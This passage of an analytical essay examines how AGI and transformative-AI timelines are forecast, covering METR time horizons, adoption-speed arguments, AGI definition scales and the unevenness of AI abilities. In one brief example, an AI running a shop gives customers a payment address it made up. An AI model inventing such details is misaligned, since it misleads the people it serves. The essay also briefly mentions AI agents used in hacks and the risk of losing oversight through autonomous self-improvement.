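The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another problem when they reanalyzed the data. They estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared this with how long it took people. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, but above that it rose steadily with each doubling of the time. An AI therefore needs to improve much less to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and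 Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But an extrapolation to 167 hours assumes that the next few doublings will be about as hard as the last few, and the data contain very little evidence about tasks that long.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, shows how easily error bars can understate this uncertainty. It extends METR's trend to a workday, week, month and year of human work, and gives a range of dates for each by repeatedly refitting the trend with different selections of models. The paper warns that these ranges leave out uncertainty about METR's tasks, and that the dates hold only if the trend continues.

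Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks far longer than the earlier ones, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Longer tasks help with the 16-hour ceiling, but they don't show whether the horizon measures the ability forecasters want to know about.

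### What the tests leave out

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check whether the AI has succeeded. Much real work depends on other people, unwritten knowledge or goals that change. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the AI is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones.

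The length of a task also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on problems from METR's software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. A month of work for a contractor might therefore be about 9 to 33 hours of work for an experienced employee. An AI that could do a contractor's month of work would need between two and four more doublings to do the employee's, or roughly 9 to 17 months at the four-month rate.

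The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than METR's trend implies. He thinks this gap is widening, and says that OpenAI's own 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, someone could forecast METR's results correctly and still be badly wrong about when AI will do a researcher's work.

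METR has tried other ways to measure AI's research ability, with less impressive results. In the November update, it asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Newsroom America also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, METR compared how much AI and people must spend to get the same improvement in a research project. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the experiment, which used a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

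METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% increase in training speed, though it considers the figure very uncertain. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt and estimated the budget at which AI and people would achieve equal gains. Below that budget, AI is the better value. The break-even budgets ranged from $0 to $3,300, and the best model made training about 1.5% faster.

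An AI might finish a week-long programming task, fail to design a useful test, and be worth a few thousand dollars of research spending. Hendrycks and colleagues treat autonomous AI research as one specific ability, but a forecaster still has to choose a test for it, and different tests could give very different dates. This problem is milder than it is for AGI because people can see which tests the AI has passed and argue about what is missing.

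### Which abilities add up to transformation

Adding more milestones doesn't solve the problem of choosing the right ones. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) collects 125 forecasts from the websites Metaculus and Manifold, as they stood in June, on topics including AI-made films, robots that fold laundry and the replacement of call-center workers. The list is useful for someone who runs a call center, but nobody could use it to work out when AI will transform society, because it has no rule for combining the forecasts. It also includes forecasts for AGI, with a 49% chance before 2030 and a 57% chance before 2031.

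Counting the milestones AI has met wouldn't provide that rule. An AI might prepare tax returns as accurately as an accountant but be unable to notice that a client has left out a source of income and persuade him to explain it. It could meet dozens of other milestones without getting any better at that. The kind of graph Cremer and Whittlestone propose might show which missing ability matters most, but the experts would first have to agree on what transformation requires.

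Kwa and colleagues connect their milestone to transformation only cautiously, saying they can't rule out that an AI able to do month-long tasks, even half the time, would be transformative. Forecasting a date for transformative AI would require a stronger claim about what such a system would do to the economy. Cotra faced the same difficulty when she assumed that a certain amount of computing power would produce a transformative model. Hendrycks and colleagues don't face it, because they want warning of three particular dangers, any one of which would be reason enough to act.

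## The case that adoption, not a capability, sets the date

Someone who forecasts AI's abilities, whether by one general milestone or many specific ones, must also estimate when those abilities will affect society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most of the wait will come after AI has the abilities. They argued in May 2025 that AGI is not a milestone, because there is no level of ability at which AI will suddenly start to transform society. People first have to build useful products, learn to work with them, reorganize their firms and change laws, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades.

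Narayanan and Kapoor do expect a transformation. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies too. In a Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said AI might be as transformative as electricity or the industrial revolutions. Their argument also doesn't require AI progress to slow down. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved toward their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

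### Why AGI would not be like the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI companies treat AGI the way the Manhattan Project treated the atomic bomb. The bomb was a sensible milestone because nobody who saw it explode could doubt that it worked. It also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War and changing the balance of power between states. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AGI to be hard to recognize and to have no immediate effect.

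Narayanan and Kapoor use OpenAI's o3 model to show why people would struggle to recognize AGI. When o3 came out, some commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a far more competent system of the same design, which can find any web page and download any program it needs. It would be superhuman at chess because it could download a chess engine, and it might meet several definitions of AGI. But it couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it would fail badly at many real jobs.

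As for immediate effects, they point out that even during the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year. It was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Workers also adapt. Once AI does a task cheaply, the task is worth less, and people move to tasks that AI can't do yet.

This is a good argument against waiting to act until someone announces AGI. It is weaker against a funder like Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know roughly how many years it had and didn't need to recognize the day AGI arrived. But if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about adoption, such a funder would still expect the economic effects too early.

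### What AI can do and what people let it do

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish an AI's capability, which is how well it can solve specified tasks, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Researchers can measure capability by testing the AI alone, but power depends on what people connect the AI to and let it do. An AI might choose cancer treatments as well as a specialist, but a hospital decides whether it may prescribe them.

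Narayanan and Kapoor find that Dario Amodei's description of "powerful AI" mixes capabilities with powers that people must grant. Amodei lists capabilities such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels, but also activities such as ordering materials and directing experiments, which an AI can do only if somebody gives it the accounts and the authority. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore reject the idea that people will inevitably lose control of AI once it reaches some level of ability. They think businesses will have strong reasons to supervise their AI systems, as they did with self-driving cars, and that governments can strengthen those reasons through regulation.

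The distinction between capability and power is useful, but people don't always choose how much power an AI has. Capability sometimes produces power directly, because an AI that is good enough at breaking into computers can gain access that nobody meant it to have. AI agents carried out several high-profile hacks in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

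### Three kinds of definition

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to AI's impact, its internal workings or its behavior on tests. They find a serious flaw in each kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an impact definition is the one in OpenAI's charter, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work. They like its focus on effects but say it describes the state of the world, not an AI system. For example, medical researchers run large experiments on people, which Narayanan and Kapoor think society shouldn't and won't let AI do, so AI will not be able to do the whole job however capable it becomes. They call it a category error to put an AI in a laboratory and ask whether it outperforms people at their jobs. Nobody could be sure of the answer until AI was already in use everywhere, which would be too late for a useful forecast.

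A forecaster could reply that OpenAI's definition is about what AI would do if people let it. Grace and colleagues asked their survey respondents about feasibility for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that researchers can't simulate real work convincingly enough to find out what AI would do. Their claim is about today's tests, and better tests could weaken it.

Other researchers define AGI by what happens inside the system, such as whether it plans or understands causes the way people do. These things are hard to observe, so researchers test behavior instead. The best-known example is the Turing test, in which an AI tries to pass for a person in conversation. Developers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without the humanlike internals the tests were supposed to reveal. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to transform society long before it resembles people in every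 way, so a forecast date for humanlike AI would probably be too late a date for that transformation.

Most definitions of AGI are based on behavior, usually test scores. For example, a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" depends on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Developers can train an AI to do well on such a test without making it very useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people will be able to say which system was AGI only in retrospect, from its effects.

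### What this means for forecasts of specific abilities

Their argument also applies when people treat a forecast of a specific ability as a forecast of its effects. Narayanan (2026) gave two examples in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote to machine-learning researchers. About ten years ago, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists virtually extinct within five years. Radiologists have since adopted AI enthusiastically, and their number has grown. AI translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago, but the number of human translators has stayed about the same. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it done.

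Suppose METR's trend continues and an AI can do month-long software tasks in 2027. A hospital that wants to replace its patient-records system would still have to decide what it needs, move the old records, train the nurses and satisfy a regulator. A forecaster who correctly predicted the AI's ability would also need to forecast how long hospitals take to do all this in order to say when patients would notice a difference.

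This objection hardly applies to the dangers that worry Hendrycks and colleagues. A criminal who uses AI to attack a water system doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a law to change. Adoption can be slow for useful work and very fast for sabotage, so how long an AI capability takes to have an effect depends on which capability it is.

### How long adoption takes

Narayanan's main historical example is the electric factory. Before electricity, one large steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through gears and belts. Owners first tried replacing the steam boiler with an electric generator and leaving everything else alone, which didn't work. Factories benefited from electricity once owners realized they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged their factories around the assembly line. They also had to change how they trained, hired and fired workers. Narayanan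 says this took 40 years.

He expects AI to go through a similar process in "a couple of decades". But AI may not take as long as electricity did. Factories had to install wiring and new machinery, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI runs on, so firms should be able to start using it much sooner. The history of electricity alone isn't enough to predict how long they will take to reorganize around AI.

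People can be slow to use a better AI even when they already have the product. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan, who cites figures from Sam Altman showing that fewer than 1% of free ChatGPT users and fewer than 7% of paying users had been using its newer models on a given day.

Some of this caution may be sensible. Narayanan's team measured AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. An AI with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time. A company could safely give the first AI the tasks it always gets right, but would have to check all of the second one's work. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

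Narayanan lists reliability among the barriers that companies won't solve in the lab. This is the weakest part of his case, because developers can train AI to be more consistent, as they have trained it to be more accurate. If unreliability holds firms back, a capability still helps to set the date.

### What has happened in software

Software developers adopted AI early, so their work is the best current test. Narayanan divides that work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing and maintenance. He estimates that writing code was about a third of the work. If AI cut the time spent writing code to zero, the same developers could finish at most one and a half times as much.

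In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

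| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step toward a finished product. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. In a simple version where code (c) and human effort (h) count equally and both start at 1:

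output = (½ · c⁻³ + ½ · h⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If AI made code unlimited and nothing else changed, output would rise by only 26%. If AI also made the human stage twice as productive, output would reach about 2.5 times its starting level. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the example shows why the gain in output depends so much on whether AI can help with the later stages.

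Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, releases of new apps had increased in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any. The new apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, where many of the benefits could be.

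McKinsey's August 2026 survey found a similar gap outside software. More firms were scaling up AI agents, but the share reporting an effect on profits was flat.

This evidence supports the claim that human work limits what firms gain from AI, but it doesn't show that the limit will last for decades. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10%, and all three generations of tools together raised them by 30%, so better tools led to more finished software within four years. Demirer and colleagues say that future models might loosen the limit by writing code that needs less review or by taking over more of the later stages.

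### Signs that adoption could be faster

Business spending on AI is growing faster than a 40-year process would suggest. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that the number of customers who brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in twelve months. Existing customers also increased their spending about ninefold, which is hard to explain if most of them were only experimenting.

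The growth has slowed, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second. Four quarters of $17 billion would total $68 billion, or roughly 0.2% of US GDP. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be nearly five times as large a year later, which is still only about 1% of GDP. A few more years of that growth would show up clearly in economic statistics.

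Revenue shows that firms are using AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor would count as early adoption. Their argument is mainly about the reorganization that follows, and Narayanan says this has not really begun even in software. So it is hard to know what evidence from the next few years would count against them. A sustained jump in productivity across several industries before 2030 would be a reasonable test, because it would mean firms had reorganized quickly or had not needed to.

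Financial Express reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. Anthropic still needed people, and its headcount had grown by about 170% in a year. Revenue grew much faster than headcount, with revenue per employee rising from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million over the same period.

The more fundamental objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. A capable AI could study how a firm works, write the software to connect its old systems, and teach the staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. Firms might also need less reorganization if AI could use the same programs and follow the same instructions as a human employee. New firms could build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from those that were slow to change.

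Narayanan is skeptical of AI as a "drop-in replacement" for workers, because the idea failed with electricity. His argument about medicine is better. Clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. An AI could shorten the paperwork and perhaps choose better drugs to test, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether the patients got better. The objection that AI could be a drop-in replacement is therefore strongest for work done on computers and weakest where people have to wait for physical processes or a change in the law.

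### What Narayanan and Kapoor concede

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their main conclusion as AI has improved. *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't". In his keynote, Narayanan went further and said AI's economic potential is "already there". On this view, AI would transform the economy over a couple of decades even if models stopped improving today. The software study gives some reason to doubt that better models matter so little, since each generation of tools increased how much developers released.

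Their main concession concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In May 2025 they doubted that it would have sudden effects, but said they could be wrong and called for early warning systems. O'Reilly also quotes them as saying that it would follow the usual patterns of adoption. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and he named recursive self-improvement as a possible cause. He still thought that achieving it in a lab would not immediately put people out of work.

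The question has since become more pressing. According to The Indian Express, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of help from AI. Human researchers were still in charge of the work.

In a September 2026 post about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, Narayanan predicted that even automating every task in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden change. People would still do the work between those tasks, because nobody can specify it clearly enough to hand it over. He made an exception for fully autonomous self-improvement, where he thinks people could lose their ability to oversee AI, and suggested that governments regulate such self-improvement directly. His position on this is close to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who had already advised governments to watch for fully autonomous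 AI research.

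## Whether AI abilities rise together enough to share one scale

Anyone who advises governments to watch for one ability, such as autonomous AI research, assumes that AI will gain its abilities at different times. If they all arrived together, planners could use a single AGI date for all of them. Suppose AI matched professionals at accounting in 2030, law in 2031 and nursing in 2032. A planner who knew only the 2031 date would be off by one year for accounting and nursing, which hardly matters. If the dates were instead 2027, 2031 and 2050, the planner would be four years late for accounting and nineteen years early for nursing.

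For one threshold to summarize AI's abilities, they have to reach the level that matters within a few years of one another, but they don't have to rise in step. Researchers use the word "jaggedness" for a system being far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Jaggedness undermines a single date only if it puts the dates for different abilities far apart.

### Scales without a finish line

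Some researchers have tried to keep a single measure of AI while giving up the single date. In 2023 Richard Ngo suggested treating AGI as a spectrum defined by time. An AI is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time t to do the task. The time limit applies only to the experts, and Ngo set aside how much computing the AI uses.

| Time the experts get | Examples of what the AI must do better |
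|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia, recognize objects in a picture |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text, look up facts |
| 1 hour | Sit an exam, do most single tasks in an office job |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal, develop a new app |
| 1 month | Found a startup, make a scientific discovery |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo thought the systems of early 2023 were 1-second AGIs and close to 1-minute AGIs. He chose time as the scale because people find it hard to stay on course through a long project, and he expected it to be even harder for AI, partly because training on long tasks takes more computing power and yields less data. The scale continues past human ability, and Ngo pictures superintelligence as an AI that outperforms all eight billion people working together for a year.

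METR's time horizon resembles this idea but covers mainly software and research tasks. An AI with a 12-hour horizon is a 12-hour AGI only if it does as well in law, teaching and everything else.

One critic of Ngo's scale had spent a month or two working out how a new type of lidar, a laser distance sensor, would behave, which meant inventing concepts that nobody had written down. Summarizing a 10,000-page book might also take a person a month. The critic thought AI could soon write such a summary, but that language models might never do the lidar work. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but he expected it to happen closer together than people would otherwise think. His scale is useful only to the extent that he is right.

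Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a scale for rating AI systems by performance and breadth. They rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, "superhuman" but narrow. A general system gets the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, however well it does on the rest. The chatbots of September 2023 were "competent" at short essays and simple programming but only "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) at most tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them "emerging AGI". They recommended that developers also publish the mix of levels behind such a rating.

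Morris and colleagues put several definitions of AGI on one scale. They place many older definitions at the "competent" level and the one in OpenAI's charter closer to "exceptional", two levels higher. But they leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether any are compulsory. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent.

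The scale also measures breadth coarsely. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure AI agents, reports Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel's objection that the scale can only class a system as "narrow" or "general". An AI that could do all of a hospital's office work but none of its medical work would fit neither label well. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead propose several levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

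The most precise of these scales is a percentage, proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of human test results. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and 100 points means AGI. They adapt the tests for AI, and some of the questions are very easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Todd had this proposal in mind when he said that GPT-5 fell well short of AGI.

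| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models are now old, but the comparison is still useful. The total more than doubled in two years, while three of the ten abilities did not improve. A straight line through the two totals reaches 100 in about 2028, while one through the scores for storing long-term memories stays at zero forever. Neither is a serious forecast, but anyone who looked only at the total would miss the conflict between them.

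The score also measures something different from the other scales. It compares AI with an educated adult, whereas Morris and colleagues compare it with people skilled at the task in question. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, so an AI that scored 100 might still be a poor substitute for an electrician or a tax lawyer.

### What an average can hide

Consider two imaginary systems, each scored from 0 to 100 on the ten abilities. The first gets 57 on everything. The second gets 100 on five abilities and 14 on the other five. Their averages are the same:

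(10 × 57) ÷ 10 = 57

(5 × 100 + 5 × 14) ÷ 10 = 57

Suppose the second system is strong in knowledge, writing, mathematics, reasoning and retrieving facts. A law firm could already use it to draft arguments, and a criminal might use it to plan an attack, but it would be very bad at following a client's affairs for a year or watching a production line. The first system would have no gaps that large, but it might not do anything well enough for someone to pay for it. A government that knew only that both systems scored 57 would have no reason to treat them differently.

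An average treats a strength in one area as making up for a weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that this is wrong for general intelligence, because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for example. He replaces the average with a family of formulas:

score = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. As p falls without limit, it approaches the weakest score. The table applies the formula to the two imaginary systems and to GPT-5's published profile.

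| Summary | Even system | Uneven system | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 57 | 37 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 57 | 25 | 0 |
| Weakest ability | 57 | 14 | 0 |

Fourati reports that GPT-5's scores have an average of 58 and a geometric mean of 16. A geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, so he gets 16 only because he substitutes a tiny positive number for GPT-5's zero on storing memories. Substituting a score of 1 out of 100 would have given about 39, although nobody would notice the difference between an AI with no lasting memory and one with 1% of a person's.

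His preferred measure averages the results for all values of p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. He argues that these scores are more realistic because they are close to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. This is weak support, because a score of 24 on one scale and 18 on an unrelated one can be close by chance, and either test could have been made harder or easier.

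Judging a system by its weakest ability has problems of its own. An AI with perfect scores in nine areas and no hearing would score 0, the same as an AI that could do nothing. Yet an AI that can't hear could still be a brilliant mathematician, as deaf people can be. Fourati also notes that a score based on the minimum changes only when the weakest ability improves, so years of progress in other abilities would not raise it.

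How much a weakness matters depends on the job and on whether the weakness can be worked around. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers make up for AI's lack of lasting memory by giving it very long inputs, such as all the code for a program. This works for an afternoon's programming but not for work that builds on weeks of experience. An average is therefore about right for the first job, but the weakest ability is a better guide to the second, so no single value of p suits both.

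Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They warn that their total score "could be misleading", since an AI could score 90% overall but have amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile. They also say that other weights would be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, credits them with taking their list of abilities from a theory that they can't revise to suit themselves. But it finds that they still choose the weights, how to combine the scores, and the conditions for testing memory.

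### Evidence that abilities rise together

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists developed the idea of general intelligence from this pattern. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found the same pattern in AI. They compared 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics, and models that did well on one test usually did well on the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this study and another as evidence that AI's abilities correlate strongly with the computing power used in a model's initial training.

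This is the best evidence for the threshold framing. If more computing power improves most abilities at once, it makes sense to forecast one overall level of ability, as Cotra did. The evidence also suggests that an AI's past test results help predict how it would do on tests it hasn't taken.

Epoch AI relies on this in its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number for each model. A simple average wouldn't work, because developers test their models on different things, and old tests become too easy to separate new models. Epoch AI instead estimates each model's capability together with the difficulty of each test:

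expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. If one model has taken tests X and Y and another has taken Y and Z, their scores on Y show how the two models compare, and their other scores show how hard X and Z are relative to Y. With enough such overlaps, Epoch AI can put an early chatbot and a current model on the same scale, even if no single test suits both.

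The index is useful for seeing whether AI progress has sped up, but it can't prove that abilities share one scale, because the formula gives each model a single capability number whether or not one number describes it well. If a developer trained a model only to write code, its coding scores would be higher than the formula predicts and its other scores lower, and its index value would fall somewhere in between. One number is enough if these errors are small and random, but not if scores on the same kinds of tests are consistently above or below the predictions. The index also has no point marked "human", so a forecaster who wanted a date for AGI would still have to decide what index value to wait for.

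Strong correlations can also exist alongside very uneven abilities. Imagine three generations of a model with these scores, where 100 is the level of a skilled person:

| | Mathematics | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 20 | 5 |
| Second generation | 60 | 15 |
| Third generation | 95 | 30 |

The correlation between mathematical and visual ability is 0.99, yet the gap between them grows from 15 points to 65. Mathematics has almost reached human level, while vision is still far below it. The correlation means that better models are better at both. A forecaster who gives a single date needs evidence that both will reach human level at around the same time, which a correlation doesn't provide.

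### Evidence that they stay uneven

An experiment with management consultants made "jagged" a popular description of AI abilities. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues studied 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, such as proposing ideas for a new product, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. On this problem, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without.

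How difficult people found a task did not predict whether GPT-4 could do it, so the consultants had trouble telling when to trust it. But the researchers had picked the harder problem because GPT-4 failed at it, so their result shows that such problems existed in 2023, not how common they were. Newer models may solve that problem easily.

Helen Toner gives more recent examples in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025. A year earlier, the best models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines crossed once or twice. When Anthropic let its AI Claude run a small office shop, it stocked the shelves and set prices, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and gave customers a payment address it had made up.

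Failures like these don't last long, so a list of them is poor evidence about 2030. Toner's reasons for expecting unevenness to continue are more important:

- Developers can train AI intensively where it is easy to check an answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder to check a business strategy or a plan for a child's summer.
- Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a chatbot. A colleague of Toner's who manages grants at a university has to know which official instructions are out of date and whom to call for an exception.
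- In some settings, such as the military, other people are trying to make the AI fail.
- Work that people could mostly do remotely may still depend on physical experience. Toner doubts that an AI could easily replace a senior scientist who advises on experiments by phone after 40 years in laboratories.

She does not think any of these is impossible for AI. People who disagree with her often expect AI to automate AI research and use it to fix its own weaknesses, and she allows that they might be right. Her first reason would still apply to some extent, because even an automated researcher would need to find out whether a business strategy was good, which might take years.

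In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Mollick calls language models' inability to permanently learn new tasks a major source of jaggedness. This weakness affects many jobs at once and is consistent with GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories. Mollick says it may be harder to fix than researchers expect. If so, AI could become superhuman in many areas without ever being able to do everything people do.

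There is also some evidence that AI is becoming more even. Google DeepMind researchers proposed a "jaggedness index" in January 2026. Morris, Dan Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare an AI's score on each task with the human average:

z = (AI's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores, each capped at a limit such as 3 so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the others. An AI that was exactly two standard deviations better than people at everything would score 0, as would one that was equally bad at everything. The AI is compared with a group of people because any one person's abilities are uneven too.

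| | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

Google's newer model did better on both tests and was also more even across them. Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and it also calls for caution because the mathematics test has only 15 questions, of which Gemini 3 Pro already averaged 14.25. A perfect score would give a z of only 2.50, so the score for the model's best ability had almost no room to rise while the weaker one caught up. Full marks on both tests would lower the index to about 0.47, whatever had happened to the model's real abilities. The mathematics score is also relative to experts, while the puzzle score is relative to ordinary people. If both were compared with the same people, the gap would probably be much wider.

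Results from late 2026 still look uneven. When METR tested models in November, it found them poor at designing useful tests of AI, even though AI agents had already carried out several high-profile hacks.

*A Definition of AGI* lists AI that could engineer a pandemic and AI that could wage cyberwarfare separately from AGI, and says that such systems could arrive before or after AGI. This fits the advice Hendrycks and colleagues gave in *Superintelligence Strategy* to watch particular abilities.

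### Whether "all tasks" still makes sense

Sarma and colleagues accept that AI might stay exceptional in some areas and poor in others. Some general thresholds would still be meaningful in that case. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for example, requires machines to be able to do every task, and they either meet that standard or they don't, however unevenly they got there. But the date of HLMI is only the date when machines become able to do the last task.

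For thresholds that require only "most" tasks, the share of tasks an AI can complete can be a poor measure of how far away the threshold is. An AI that has reached human level in 80% of areas might be a year from the goal if developers already know how to improve the rest, or decades away if one of the missing abilities needs a discovery that nobody has made.

GPT-4's scores show how hard it is to tell which weaknesses will last. In 2023 it scored zero on four of the ten abilities: reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing and speech, and storing long-term memories. Two of the zeros were there simply because GPT-4 could not process images or sound. By 2025, GPT-5 scored 7, 4 and 6 points on the first three abilities but still zero on storing memories. All four zeros had counted equally in GPT-4's total, although memory storage was much further from being solved than the others.

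### What data would settle it

The most direct evidence would be a record of when AI reaches human level in each of many areas. To build it, researchers would give every major model the same tests for several years and compare the results with those of the same group of skilled people. A single date would have been a good summary if AI passed the typical skilled person in most areas within a span of two or three years, but it would have left out most of what planners needed if the span were fifteen years.

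Nobody has such a record. Morris and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that "jaggedness is not yet measured". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on Google DeepMind's levels, says existing tests do not cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. It proposes a new list of mental abilities as a first step.

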